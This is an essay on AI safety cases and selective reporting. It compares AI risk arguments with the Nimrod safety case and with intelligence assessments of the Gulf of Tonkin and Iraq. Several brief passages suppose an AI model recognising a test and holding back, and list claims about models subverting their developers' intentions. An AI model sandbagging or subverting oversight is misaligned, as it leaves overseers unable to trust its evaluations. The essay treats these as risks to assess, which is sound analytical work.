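The wording of a claim can change between the lower levels of a safety case and the top. Barrett and colleagues took a claim from a published template, that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", and used invented details to illustrate how a developer might support it. In one branch of the argument, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. In another, no new type of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, so an attack that used AI wouldn't either. A decision-maker who read only the top-level claim would see "no risk", although the argument below it allows for losses of up to $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues noted that the argument was incomplete, partly because it counted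 only financial harm.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the original template has a different weakness. The template supports the same claim directly with evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

### Six claims at 95%

Suppose that the developer is 95% confident in each of the six claims, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The conclusion needs all six, so the developer's confidence that the whole argument holds should be

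$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$

Someone who checks the claims one at a time will find each very probable, and may well feel almost as sure of the conclusion. But there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one claim is false. The false impression comes entirely from how people combine probabilities, not from anything the author has hidden.

The 74% is confidence in the argument, not in the model's safety. If the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model may still be harmless, but the developer hasn't shown that it is.

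The figure changes if the claims depend on each other. With each claim still at 95%, confidence in the conclusion could be anywhere from 70%, if no two claims are ever false together, to 95%, if all six are always true or false together. If there is a 4% chance of a single mistake that would make all six false, and the remaining doubts are independent, the conclusion has about a 90% chance of being right. That is higher than the 74% for independent claims, but the dependence makes the case more fragile. If the chance of the shared mistake were really 20%, confidence in every claim would drop to 79%, and confidence in the conclusion to 75%.

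Dependence does more harm when a developer offers two arguments for the same claim, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. If each has a 10% chance of failing and they are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. If both rely on an assumption that has an 8% chance of being wrong, they will fail together at least 8% of the time. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly warn that engineers can't assume backup components in critical systems will fail independently, even though using different designs does make a system more reliable.

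Barrett and colleagues worked backwards from the conclusion of a safety case fragment with seven components, all of them necessary. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. They got this figure both by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts, a more cautious method. They thought developers would find it very hard to be that confident in claims about uncertain future events, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components.

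Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting a figure on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method that Barrett and colleagues used, give little weight to its absolute values and recommend it for comparing versions of an argument. The 74% is similarly useful as a warning about long chains of plausible claims.

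### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

The calculation assumes that 95% is an honest estimate. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers are well placed to make one, because writing a safety case involves motivated reasoning. Psychologists distinguish between reasoning to find out what is true and reasoning to reach a particular answer, and a developer that wants to release a model wants to conclude that it is safe.

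One-sided argument may lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret evidence in its favour. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer that tests a model's hacking ability on tasks less likely to reveal it. This may be unintentional, because the tests may have seemed sensible to a team that already thought the model was weak. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in this kind of work.

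One check is to ask how much the evidence changed anyone's mind. If *C* is a claim and *E* is the evidence for it, a simple measure is

P(*C* given *E*) − P(*C*)

A team that was 95% sure before the tests and 96% sure afterwards can truthfully report 96% confidence "in light of the test results", but the tests added only one percentage point. Readers who don't share the team's starting assumption should be much less confident.

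### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct, and that the design had contained this danger for decades.

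BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's own Nimrod team completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. They did the work between 2001 and 2005, when the aircraft had been flying for about 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved assumed an aircraft with that record must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

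BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave its customer the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The ministry's team did not press for the information. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

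Not telling the customer about the unfinished work was a material omission, because the ministry's team could hardly have accepted the task as complete if it had known the figures. But Haddon-Cave also found errors of fact, analysis and risk rating in the safety case, including in its assessment of the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began. Disclosing the open hazards would not have corrected these errors, because a hazard wrongly rated as tolerable looks settled. Only an engineer who went back to the aircraft or its drawings could have found such a mistake.

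Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. The accident is a good example of how a customer can come to accept a bad safety case, but the omission of the fire risk explains only part of what went wrong.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself makes safety cases one-sided, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. She wanted them instead to look for ways the system could cause harm, starting while they can still change the design. She also complained that there was very little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

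Similar objections have come up in AI. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that "building an argument for safety" may encourage motivated reasoning at the expense of objective risk assessment. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

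Defenders reply that developers who don't write a safety case must still decide whether their system is safe, and that a written argument exposes their assumptions to critics. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues had to add a claim that the developer would detect the attack, revise its safety case and shut the system down with no delay between these steps. Because that claim is written down, a reviewer can question whether it is realistic.

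Writing the argument may also help the author. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He says safety cases made him think about problems too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, if a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Feakins and colleagues accept much of the criticism but direct it at how AI researchers have used the method. In established industries, engineers are supposed to start the safety case during design, base it on a systematic search for hazards, and update it until the system goes out of service. Aircraft, they write, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They argue that work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the decision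 to deploy a finished model, which could lead to "paper safety", their term for documents that rubber-stamp a decision. The Nimrod's safety case had the same weakness, as it was produced three decades after the aircraft was designed.

I think this reply answers Leveson's point about timing better than her point about bias, because an engineer can start early and still look mainly for evidence that the system is safe. None of the replies provides the evidence she said was missing, which would show that systems with safety cases turn out safer than those without.

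### How to challenge a safety case

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the safety case method, requires authors to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Some defeaters are reasons to think the claim is false, such as the model having completed an attack in another test. Others are reasons to distrust the evidence, such as scoring software that recorded successes as failures. A defeater may also be a reason why accurate evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because the model recognised the test and held back.

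Barrett and colleagues suggest starting the search within the team that writes the case. Team members hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the case has failed and ask why it most likely did. They also work through a checklist, which includes checking whether a key word changes its meaning. For example, "uplift", or help to an attacker, might have to meet a stricter standard in the conclusion than in the supporting claims.

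The authors then have to answer each defeater or record it as unresolved. Under Assurance 2.0, if nobody can settle a doubt about a necessary claim, that claim and every claim above it, including the conclusion, count as unsupported. BAE could not have presented the Nimrod's safety case as complete under that rule. However, authors may accept a doubt as a residual risk if they judge it small enough, and Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making that judgment.

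Another way to counter bias is to commission a counter-case, a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. For the invented model, the writer of the counter-case would try to show that the model can help with serious cyberattacks, starting with the runs in which it did best. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend both a counter-case and a search for contrary evidence.

Feakins and colleagues are wary of a similar proposal, to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave, who recommended the name "risk case" after the Nimrod inquiry, wanted a shorter and more practical safety case. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether a separate opposing document would work.

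Finally, people with no part in writing the case should challenge it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that experts from elsewhere in the company do this first, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers, and that its writers revise the case after each round. They compare the process to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both biased but largely correct each other. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

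The comparison with a trial works only if the challengers can see the evidence and do read it. QinetiQ was independent of BAE but did not read the reports. An AI developer's critics may be willing to read its records but unable to obtain them. Some do get access, as METR has for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

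OpenAI's proposal asks for technical safeguards, management controls and investigations of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes safeguards such as checking training data, tracking whether models recognise tests, and keeping tamper-proof records of their actions. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

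Two of the management controls come close to requiring contrary evidence. The blogger thezvi lists them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* as "Dissents (pre-mortems)" and "Residual risk completeness". Dissenting staff could raise reasons to doubt the conclusion, and a complete list of residual risks would record those that remained. But a developer could do both without commissioning a counter-case or letting outsiders see the objections. A manager's veto is also of limited use if the safety case leaves out the reasons to use it. The ministry's team could likewise have refused to accept the Nimrod's safety case, but did not.

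OpenAI asks for a safety case during training, which partly answers the complaint that AI developers start them too late. But its guidelines do not cover deployment, and Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting one system's safety argument into separate cases for different stages.

By November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving on to each new stage. It also brought in four outside organisations, whose work thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might subvert their developers' intentions:

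- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are not independent. If the last claim is false, models may have attempted subversion without anyone noticing, which would also weaken the evidence for the third.

### Can a list of doubts be selective?

Recording defeaters makes some omissions harder, but an author can select among doubts as easily as among results. Take the invented developer whose model completed 6 of 40 cyberattack tasks in the standard round and 22 of 40 with better tools. Suppose that it writes a safety case using only the first result, and includes this entry:

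> Doubt: better tools might raise the score. Response: we gave the model the same tools as in our previous evaluations.

Both sentences are true, but a reader will probably be more reassured than if the developer had never raised the subject, because the entry suggests that somebody investigated and found no cause for concern.

A developer could also fill the list with objections that are easy to answer. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering an objection should merely restore a reader's earlier confidence or raise it further, and this tactic works only if readers raise it. If a reader starts out 75% confident and raises her odds by a tenth for each answered objection, ten answers would take her to about 89%, even if the developer knew them all before it started writing. A cautious reader should therefore raise her confidence for an answer only if the objection could have succeeded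 and somebody made a real effort to test it.

Even if a safety case lists every objection, readers may not see them all. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping answered defeaters in the case but "typically hidden and optionally revealed", because safety cases can be very long and the old objections mainly help later developers and evaluators. Hiding a properly answered objection does little harm. If the answer is weak, though, a reader who opens the hidden entry is the most likely to notice, and someone who relies on a short summary will not.

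A counter-case is harder to manipulate if its author has access to the test records and the developer can't edit the result. That author would have a strong incentive to find the later round and report the 22 completed tasks on the first page. The author can also exaggerate, and a reader who saw only the counter-case might come away too alarmed. Readers need both the safety case and the counter-case, and preferably each side's reply to the other.

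None of this guarantees that anyone will think of the objection that matters. thezvi wrote of OpenAI's "Residual risk completeness" that he still worried about the "enumeration pattern". Bloomfield and Rushby set an even higher standard, that the authors should be unable to think of any new information that would change their judgment. The people who thought the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years might have believed they met that standard.

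## Intelligence assessments of the Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq

Like AI safety reports, intelligence assessments describe dangers to readers who mostly can't check the evidence. In 1964 and 2002, American agencies reported threats that did not exist, and both times their reports helped a president take the country further into war. Investigators later compared the agencies' files with what the agencies had told their readers. They found much selective presentation but also many ordinary mistakes, and separating the effects of the two takes some care.

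### The night of 4 August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this attack as beyond doubt. It left a single bullet hole in the Maddox. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, and President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases. Congress then passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, with only two senators voting against it. The resolution gave Johnson legal cover to use whatever force he wanted in Southeast Asia.

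The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin almost certainly never happened. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* reconstructs what did happen. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote the study for the agency's own journal in 2001. The NSA released it to the public in 2005.

The trouble began that evening, when American listeners at Phu Bai in South Vietnam intercepted the first part of a message telling three North Vietnamese boats to get ready for "military operations". They sent an urgent alert that the boats might be about to attack the destroyers. But the message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long journey. A navy listening post at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat. San Miguel gave its report a lower priority, so it came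 out about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, did not know that the alert was an interpretation and took it for an intercepted plan to attack his ships. His crews soon reacted to radar contacts that appeared and vanished. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the two ships swerved to avoid over two dozen reported torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that their sonar had picked up noise from the ships' own propellers. Pilots overhead saw no boats. Within an hour of the end of the action, Herrick reported that it "leaves many doubts".

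Phu Bai undermined its own warning at almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, when it reported that one of the three boats was damaged and needed a tow to port. The other two spent the night helping with the salvage, but nobody withdrew the warning.

In Washington, a translation that the NSA issued that afternoon seemed to remove the doubts. In it, a North Vietnamese naval authority claimed to have shot down two planes and added that "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the military chiefs met and concluded that the attack was real. They relied on five pieces of evidence, two of which came from this one translation.

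The NSA's translation was badly wrong. San Miguel had translated the crucial words as "two comrades", but the NSA changed "comrades" to "ships". Hanyok couldn't establish why, because the decrypted Vietnamese text is missing. The NSA had also combined two separate messages. The first probably described the fighting of 2 August. In the second, the North Vietnamese reported seeing aircraft fall into the sea, but they had probably seen flares and starshells the Americans used to light up their targets.

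The timing should have raised suspicion too. The North Vietnamese had the first message ready to send barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, so somebody must have drafted it near the start of the supposed battle, too early to report how it ended. The NSA's analysts did not point this out. Officials received the translation after the shooting had stopped and took it for a report on the battle.

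The significance of the timing was omitted, but the statement "two ships" was false, so a reader who believed it was misled by the statement itself rather than by a faulty inference from true facts.

### Six products out of 59

The NSA's conduct in the following weeks comes closer to selective presentation. It issued five summary and situation reports between 5 and 7 August and completed a chronology in October. It continued to maintain that the second attack had happened, and supported this official version with only 15 published intelligence reports. Hanyok's study drew on 122 relevant products (the agency's word for its reports, translations and technical supplements), as well as messages, interviews and watch-centre notes. He found that the summaries and the chronology left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercept material.

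The clearest count of omitted intelligence is for the October chronology. Hanyok identified 59 products relevant to the events of 4 August. Lieutenant Colonel Delmar Lang, who compiled the chronology, used six of them. The 53 he left out included reports of the salvage work and messages in which the North Vietnamese told their boats to keep away from the Americans.

The percentage by itself proves little. Any summary leaves out most of its sources, and six well-chosen documents could have given a fair account. But according to Hanyok, these were the only six of the 59 that anyone could read as showing aggressive intent, and the chronology's introduction described its contents as "representative samples". If Lang had drawn six products at random, the chance of getting exactly those six would have been

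$1/\binom{59}{6}$ ≈ 1 in 45 million

The phrase was false as well as misleading. Nobody expects a historian to choose documents at random, but six documents that all support one conclusion can't represent a file that mostly supports the opposite one.

The NSA also never addressed a gap in the intercepts, either in its summaries or in the chronology. During the attack of 2 August, American listeners had picked up orders from naval headquarters and reports tracking the Maddox, but they had nothing similar for the supposed attack of 4 August. On 6 August the NSA urgently asked the listening team aboard the Maddox for anything that would prove the attack, and the team replied that it had no such intercepts. As with a search for jailbreaks, finding nothing is strong evidence only if the searchers would probably have found something if it existed. The officer in charge of the team thought that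 they would have: "I can't believe that somebody wouldn't have picked up something."

Some of what the NSA did include had nothing to do with an attack. In one summary, it suggested that North Vietnamese aircraft had shadowed the destroyers. Hanyok traced this to a North Vietnamese merchant ship some 60 miles away, whose crew had reported planes that were probably American. In another summary, the NSA quoted "Khoai had met the enemy", which sounds like a report of a battle. Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo boat squadron. The original message, from early on 5 August, read "when you meet the enemy" and was an instruction to a damaged torpedo boat to be ready. The NSA gave no sources for these fragments, so readers could not look up the originals, and Hanyok needed extensive research to find them.

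Hanyok describes the fragments as genuine intercepts taken out of context, but somebody had also changed their wording. The merchant ship had reported single-propeller aircraft, which the NSA changed to "two bombers", and a message about a possible future clash became one about a clash that had already happened. So even in this case, it is hard to find a true sentence that misled readers.

The NSA did admit, in a report late on 4 August, Washington time, that the three boats in the original warning seemed not to have taken part. It then suggested that the attackers had come from another base, at Quang Khe. But the boats there carried no torpedoes and could not have covered the distance in time. By 6 August, the NSA was reporting that North Vietnamese messages "demonstrate irrefutably" that there had been a planned attack. A representative of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the NSA that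 McNamara found the summary "insufficient for his purposes", and asked whether there were any more intercepts.

The Johnson administration made its own omissions. South Vietnamese commandos had been raiding the North's coast under an American plan, and the administration never mentioned that one of their missions was under way on the night of 4 August. Knowing about the raids might have made members of Congress slower to see the destroyers as victims of unprovoked aggression, even if they had believed everything they were told about the attack.

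The order for the air strikes reached the Pacific command about an hour and a half before the NSA issued its first summary. The alert and the mistranslation therefore did more to cause the strikes than the selective summaries did. Selection helped sustain the belief afterwards. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the NSA based its answers on the October chronology and did not offer the other 90% of the products.

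### Giles's objections and Hanyok's reply

In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, rejected the charge that intelligence was skewed. He accepted Hanyok's conclusion that no attack had occurred, but pointed out that missing intercepts could not prove it. He also denied that the agency had kept the full story from the administration.

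Giles's best argument is that the NSA had distributed all its intercept reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other customers. One manager from 1964 recalled that officials wanted to do their own analysis and "weren't overly interested in what we thought". Giles also argued that the agency had passed on its doubts, even about single words, citing Johnson's knowledge of the uncertainty over "comrades" and "boats".

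Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered seven of Giles's points but did not directly address the one about distribution. Some of his evidence supports Giles. A transcript of telephone calls shows that San Miguel's "comrades" version had contributed to doubts about the attack before the strikes. The NSA's version then convinced Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, who said it "pins it down better than anything so far".

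Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean either two boats or two men. According to Hanyok, the Vietnamese words are quite distinct, and nobody could reasonably translate "comrades" as "boats". Johnson did hear that the meaning was in doubt, but the explanation he received made the wrong reading seem acceptable.

They also disagreed about the chronology. Giles described it as an internal history for a handful of readers, and it did go to only ten recipients at first. Hanyok cited an August 1964 memorandum in which Lang proposed the chronology to the directors of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency as a joint post-mortem. That makes it more official than Giles acknowledged. But few people read it in 1964, and by October the strikes were over and the resolution had passed, so it can't have misled anyone deciding on either.

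Giles's article has its own misquotation. It quotes McNamara as testifying in 1968, about the intercepts, that "it was not the deciding factor, but it justified the decision". In the transcript, a friendly senator says this and McNamara agrees. The mistake matters less than Hanyok suggests, since McNamara had just said he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. The record of 4 August is stronger evidence against Giles. That afternoon, McNamara was holding back the strikes until he had confirmation, and he let them go ahead after Sharp told him about the two "sacrificed" ships.

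Hanyok's claim that the NSA prevented decision-makers from getting the complete story is therefore too strong if it means that the agency hid the individual reports. But he is still right that the people who wrote the summaries had contrary evidence and either left it out or explained it away with a guess. Officials could have discovered this by reading every report, but people ask for summaries because they don't have time to do that.

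Hanyok called the summaries "deliberately skewed", but he found no memo or note setting out a plan. In 2006 he concluded that the skewing was "most likely deliberate". He rejected the idea that the administration had pressed the NSA for a particular answer, because the people involved firmly denied it. He thought they believed the attack had happened and rationalised the contrary evidence. If he is right, they may have been trying to tell readers what they believed was true.

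Ray Cline, who ran the CIA's analysis, recalled that he and his colleagues, by contrast, knew the information from the fleet was bad. They had instructions to give the facts "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence", because Johnson disliked uncertainty. An official who obeyed would have had to leave out the caveats his readers needed.

The NSA has not officially taken sides. NSA's *Gulf of Tonkin* introduces the released documents as their authors' opinions. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Gulf of Tonkin Incident* mentions a retired admiral and members of the Turner Joy's crew who still maintain that the attack did happen, and that Chinese boats may have carried it out.

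### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The History News Network cites a New York Times report that senior NSA officials had feared that releasing Hanyok's study would invite "uncomfortable comparisons" with flawed intelligence from a more recent war. In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies told policymakers in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and had resumed producing chemical weapons.

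After the invasion, inspectors found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, no biological weapons stocks or mobile production facilities, and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. President Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of its 2005 report, states that the assessments of these weapons "were all wrong".

Much of this was plain error. Nearly everything the agencies believed about the mobile facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. They also used information from a second source months after the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted its high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed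 Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story".

The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, given Saddam Hussein's record. It objected that this suspicion hardened until analysts took even contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. A more open report from the same analysts would still have reached the wrong conclusion. But the commission also said the agencies should have been "more candid" about what they didn't know, and several of its findings concern the presentation of the Estimate.

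The Estimate did contain caveats, including one that the agencies knew even less about the state of Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War of 1991. That caveat appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The document was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length. The commission suspected that its length encouraged people to read only the summary, called the Key Judgments, and to assume that plenty of evidence supported it.

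The wording of the Key Judgments made matters worse. The White House had asked in May 2002 for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies were still preparing it when the Senate requested the classified Estimate in September. While trying to make the two documents consistent, officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the Key Judgments. "We assess that Iraq has chemical weapons" is true if the agencies believe Iraq has them, even if they are mistaken. Without the first three words, the sentence is a claim about Iraq's weapons, which was false. Keeping the words would have made the Estimate more accurate, but readers would still have needed to know how little evidence supported the assessment.

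For example, the judgment that Iraq had recently added to its chemical weapons rested on thin evidence. Analysts saw trucks at suspected weapons sites in satellite images and judged that they were probably moving chemical weapons. They then reasoned that if weapons had already reached the army, Iraq must have been making more. The Estimate's conclusion about production did not reflect the doubt about the trucks. An analyst who was 70% sure that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, and 70% sure that such movements would mean new production, could be only 49% sure of new production based on this reasoning. The images turned out to have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

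Analysts' confidence that Iraq had biological weapons also made them more confident that it had chemical ones. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's stories about biological weapons changed their minds, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other. Readers who saw separate judgments on chemical and biological weapons had no way of knowing that both depended partly on the same fabricator.

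The phrase "most agencies believe" also concealed that the agencies had conflicting reasons for their shared conclusion. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme because of the tubes, and would not have reached that conclusion without them. The Energy Department, which had the government's experts on nuclear technology, thought that the tubes were not for centrifuges but that Iraq's other activities were enough to support the conclusion. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the other activities were insufficient, there was no case for saying that Iraq had restarted the programme. A reader who learned only that the agencies agreed would take this as added support, even though each side's reasoning undermined the other's.

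The Estimate also failed to tell readers that its analysts had leaned towards the worst case. They had done so because American troops were likely to face whatever weapons Iraq had. That approach can be sensible in planning for a war, but it is a poor guide to what is most likely. By contrast, in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the CIA told readers that it had deliberately taken an aggressive approach to connecting the evidence.

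### The President's Daily Brief

Senior officials formed their views of Iraq over a long period, from short daily articles as well as from the Estimate. Bush received a set of these articles each morning in the President's Daily Brief. The WMD Commission saw only a limited number of the articles on Iraq, but found that they had the Estimate's faults "in a magnified manner". The articles had little room to express doubt, and their headlines had none. Some headlines were more alarming than the text below them. The Commission called such headlines "snappy" and recommended replacing them with labels of two or three words.

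The articles also repeatedly used the same few sources. As in the example of one finding that readers met five times, each repetition looked like confirmation but added no new evidence. Some articles attributed information to several sources without explaining that it relied very heavily on one of them. Such an attribution could be literally true and still lead readers to overestimate how much independent evidence there was.

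Officials' questions made this worse. When an official asked about an article, the agencies often responded with another article, which also went to other officials. One official with a strong interest in Iraq could prompt a whole series, and colleagues who saw it might conclude that the subject had become more important.

CIA analysts could not correct the impression, because they often could not tell whether multiple reports came from one informant or several. Allied intelligence services had the same problem on a larger scale. They shared reports without naming the sources, so several services could rely on the same person while appearing to confirm each other. The commission thought this partly explained why so many Western agencies agreed about Iraq.

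The White House (2005) later used the commission's report to argue that the intelligence Congress saw was no different from the president's. The heading of its release quotes the finding that the intelligence in the Daily Brief was not "markedly different" from the Estimate. Underneath, the White House also printed the commission's criticism of the Brief's headlines and its "drumbeat of repetition", which had suggested many corroborating reports when there were few. The heading is accurate, but someone who read no further would think that the commission had defended the Brief.

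The finding on repetition comes closer than the others about the agencies to showing true statements that mislead. It is not a pure case, because much of the repeated information came from people who were lying. The Daily Brief therefore repeated false claims and made readers too confident in them.

Before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, serious doubts about Curveball had surfaced inside the intelligence agencies. Powell was trying to remove questionable material from his speech, but nobody told him about these doubts, even though Curveball was the main source for one of his most striking claims.

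### The British dossier and the 45-minute claim

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers. The committee had warned in those assessments that the intelligence was limited. In 2004, an official inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that the dossier left out these warnings and that readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. Butler judged that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them.

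This finding is useful to anyone who checks a safety report against its sources. A checker could have found some intelligence behind each judgment in the dossier, and the document would still have misled readers about how strong that intelligence was.

The best-known example was the claim that Iraq could have some of its chemical and biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. Intelligence officers believed this referred to short-range battlefield munitions. The dossier omitted this detail, and some newspapers took the claim as a threat to British bases in Cyprus. Butler concluded that the committee should not have included the claim without explaining what it was thought to refer to.

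Omitting that word makes the claim resemble a half-truth, but by 2004 the intelligence service that had supplied the original report also doubted its validity, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. The omission explains why people feared for Cyprus, but not why they believed Iraq had the weapons. Butler found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted the intelligence.

### Officials' statements to the public

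In a June 2008 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the public statements of Bush and other senior officials with what the intelligence agencies had told them. The committee found that the agencies' estimates generally substantiated the statements about a possible nuclear programme, but that the statements did not convey the "substantial disagreements" among the agencies. The public did not hear, for example, that the Energy Department's experts rejected the most prominent piece of evidence.

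The committee compared officials' statements with the intelligence, not with the facts in Iraq, so a false statement could pass its test. That was the right test of whether officials had reported their evidence faithfully. But the nuclear statements are only partly an example of misleading people with accurate information, because officials repeated a mistaken judgment and made it look more certain by omitting the dissent.

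The committee's finding on al-Qaeda is the closest in either affair to a pure case of accurate statements misleading through selection. The committee concluded that intelligence supported officials' statements that Iraq had been in contact with al-Qaeda, but that officials had not accurately conveyed what the agencies thought of those contacts and had left the impression that they led to substantive Iraqi cooperation or support. An official arguing for war would have little reason to mention contacts that produced no results, so listeners naturally assumed that these had produced some. One sentence on the agencies' view would have corrected that assumption.

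The committee approved the report by ten votes to five, with two Republicans joining the Democrats. The Republicans who opposed it accused the majority of being selective itself, because it had examined only the administration's statements, although Democrats in Congress had said similar things after seeing much the same intelligence. This is a reasonable complaint about how the committee assigned blame. It doesn't weaken the finding about al-Qaeda, since a statement is just as misleading when members of both parties make it.

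### Political pressure over Iraq

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any of the agencies' judgments about Iraq's weapons. The analysts all denied that it had, and many said they could not see how they might have reached any other conclusion from the evidence they had. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had also interviewed analysts and found none who had changed a judgment under pressure. However, he noted that analysts working on Iraq had faced more demands for quick answers to senior officials than any others in the agency's history.

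Some critics thought this missed the point. Colby and Baker (2014) explain in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* that the commission examined only the agencies' performance. Prados (2008) argues in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the agencies did give way to the administration. His main evidence is a July 2002 draft of the public paper on Iraq's weapons, which predates the Senate's request for the full Estimate by two months. The commission itself dated the White House's request for that paper to May, so there is little dispute about the sequence. The sequence suggests that the administration wanted a public case before it had a full assessment, but it does not show whether any analyst wrote something they did not believe.

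The commission's interviews suggest that people can slant an assessment without being ordered to or changing their minds. One senior official described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts had come to expect war. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure, but also said that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Such reluctance could affect which doubts the department raised, even if every analyst there believed the conclusion.

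Analysts at the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence told the commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. In a staff survey in April 2004, 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. Across the CIA's analytical directorate, 23% said so.

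## Reporting standards that expose omissions

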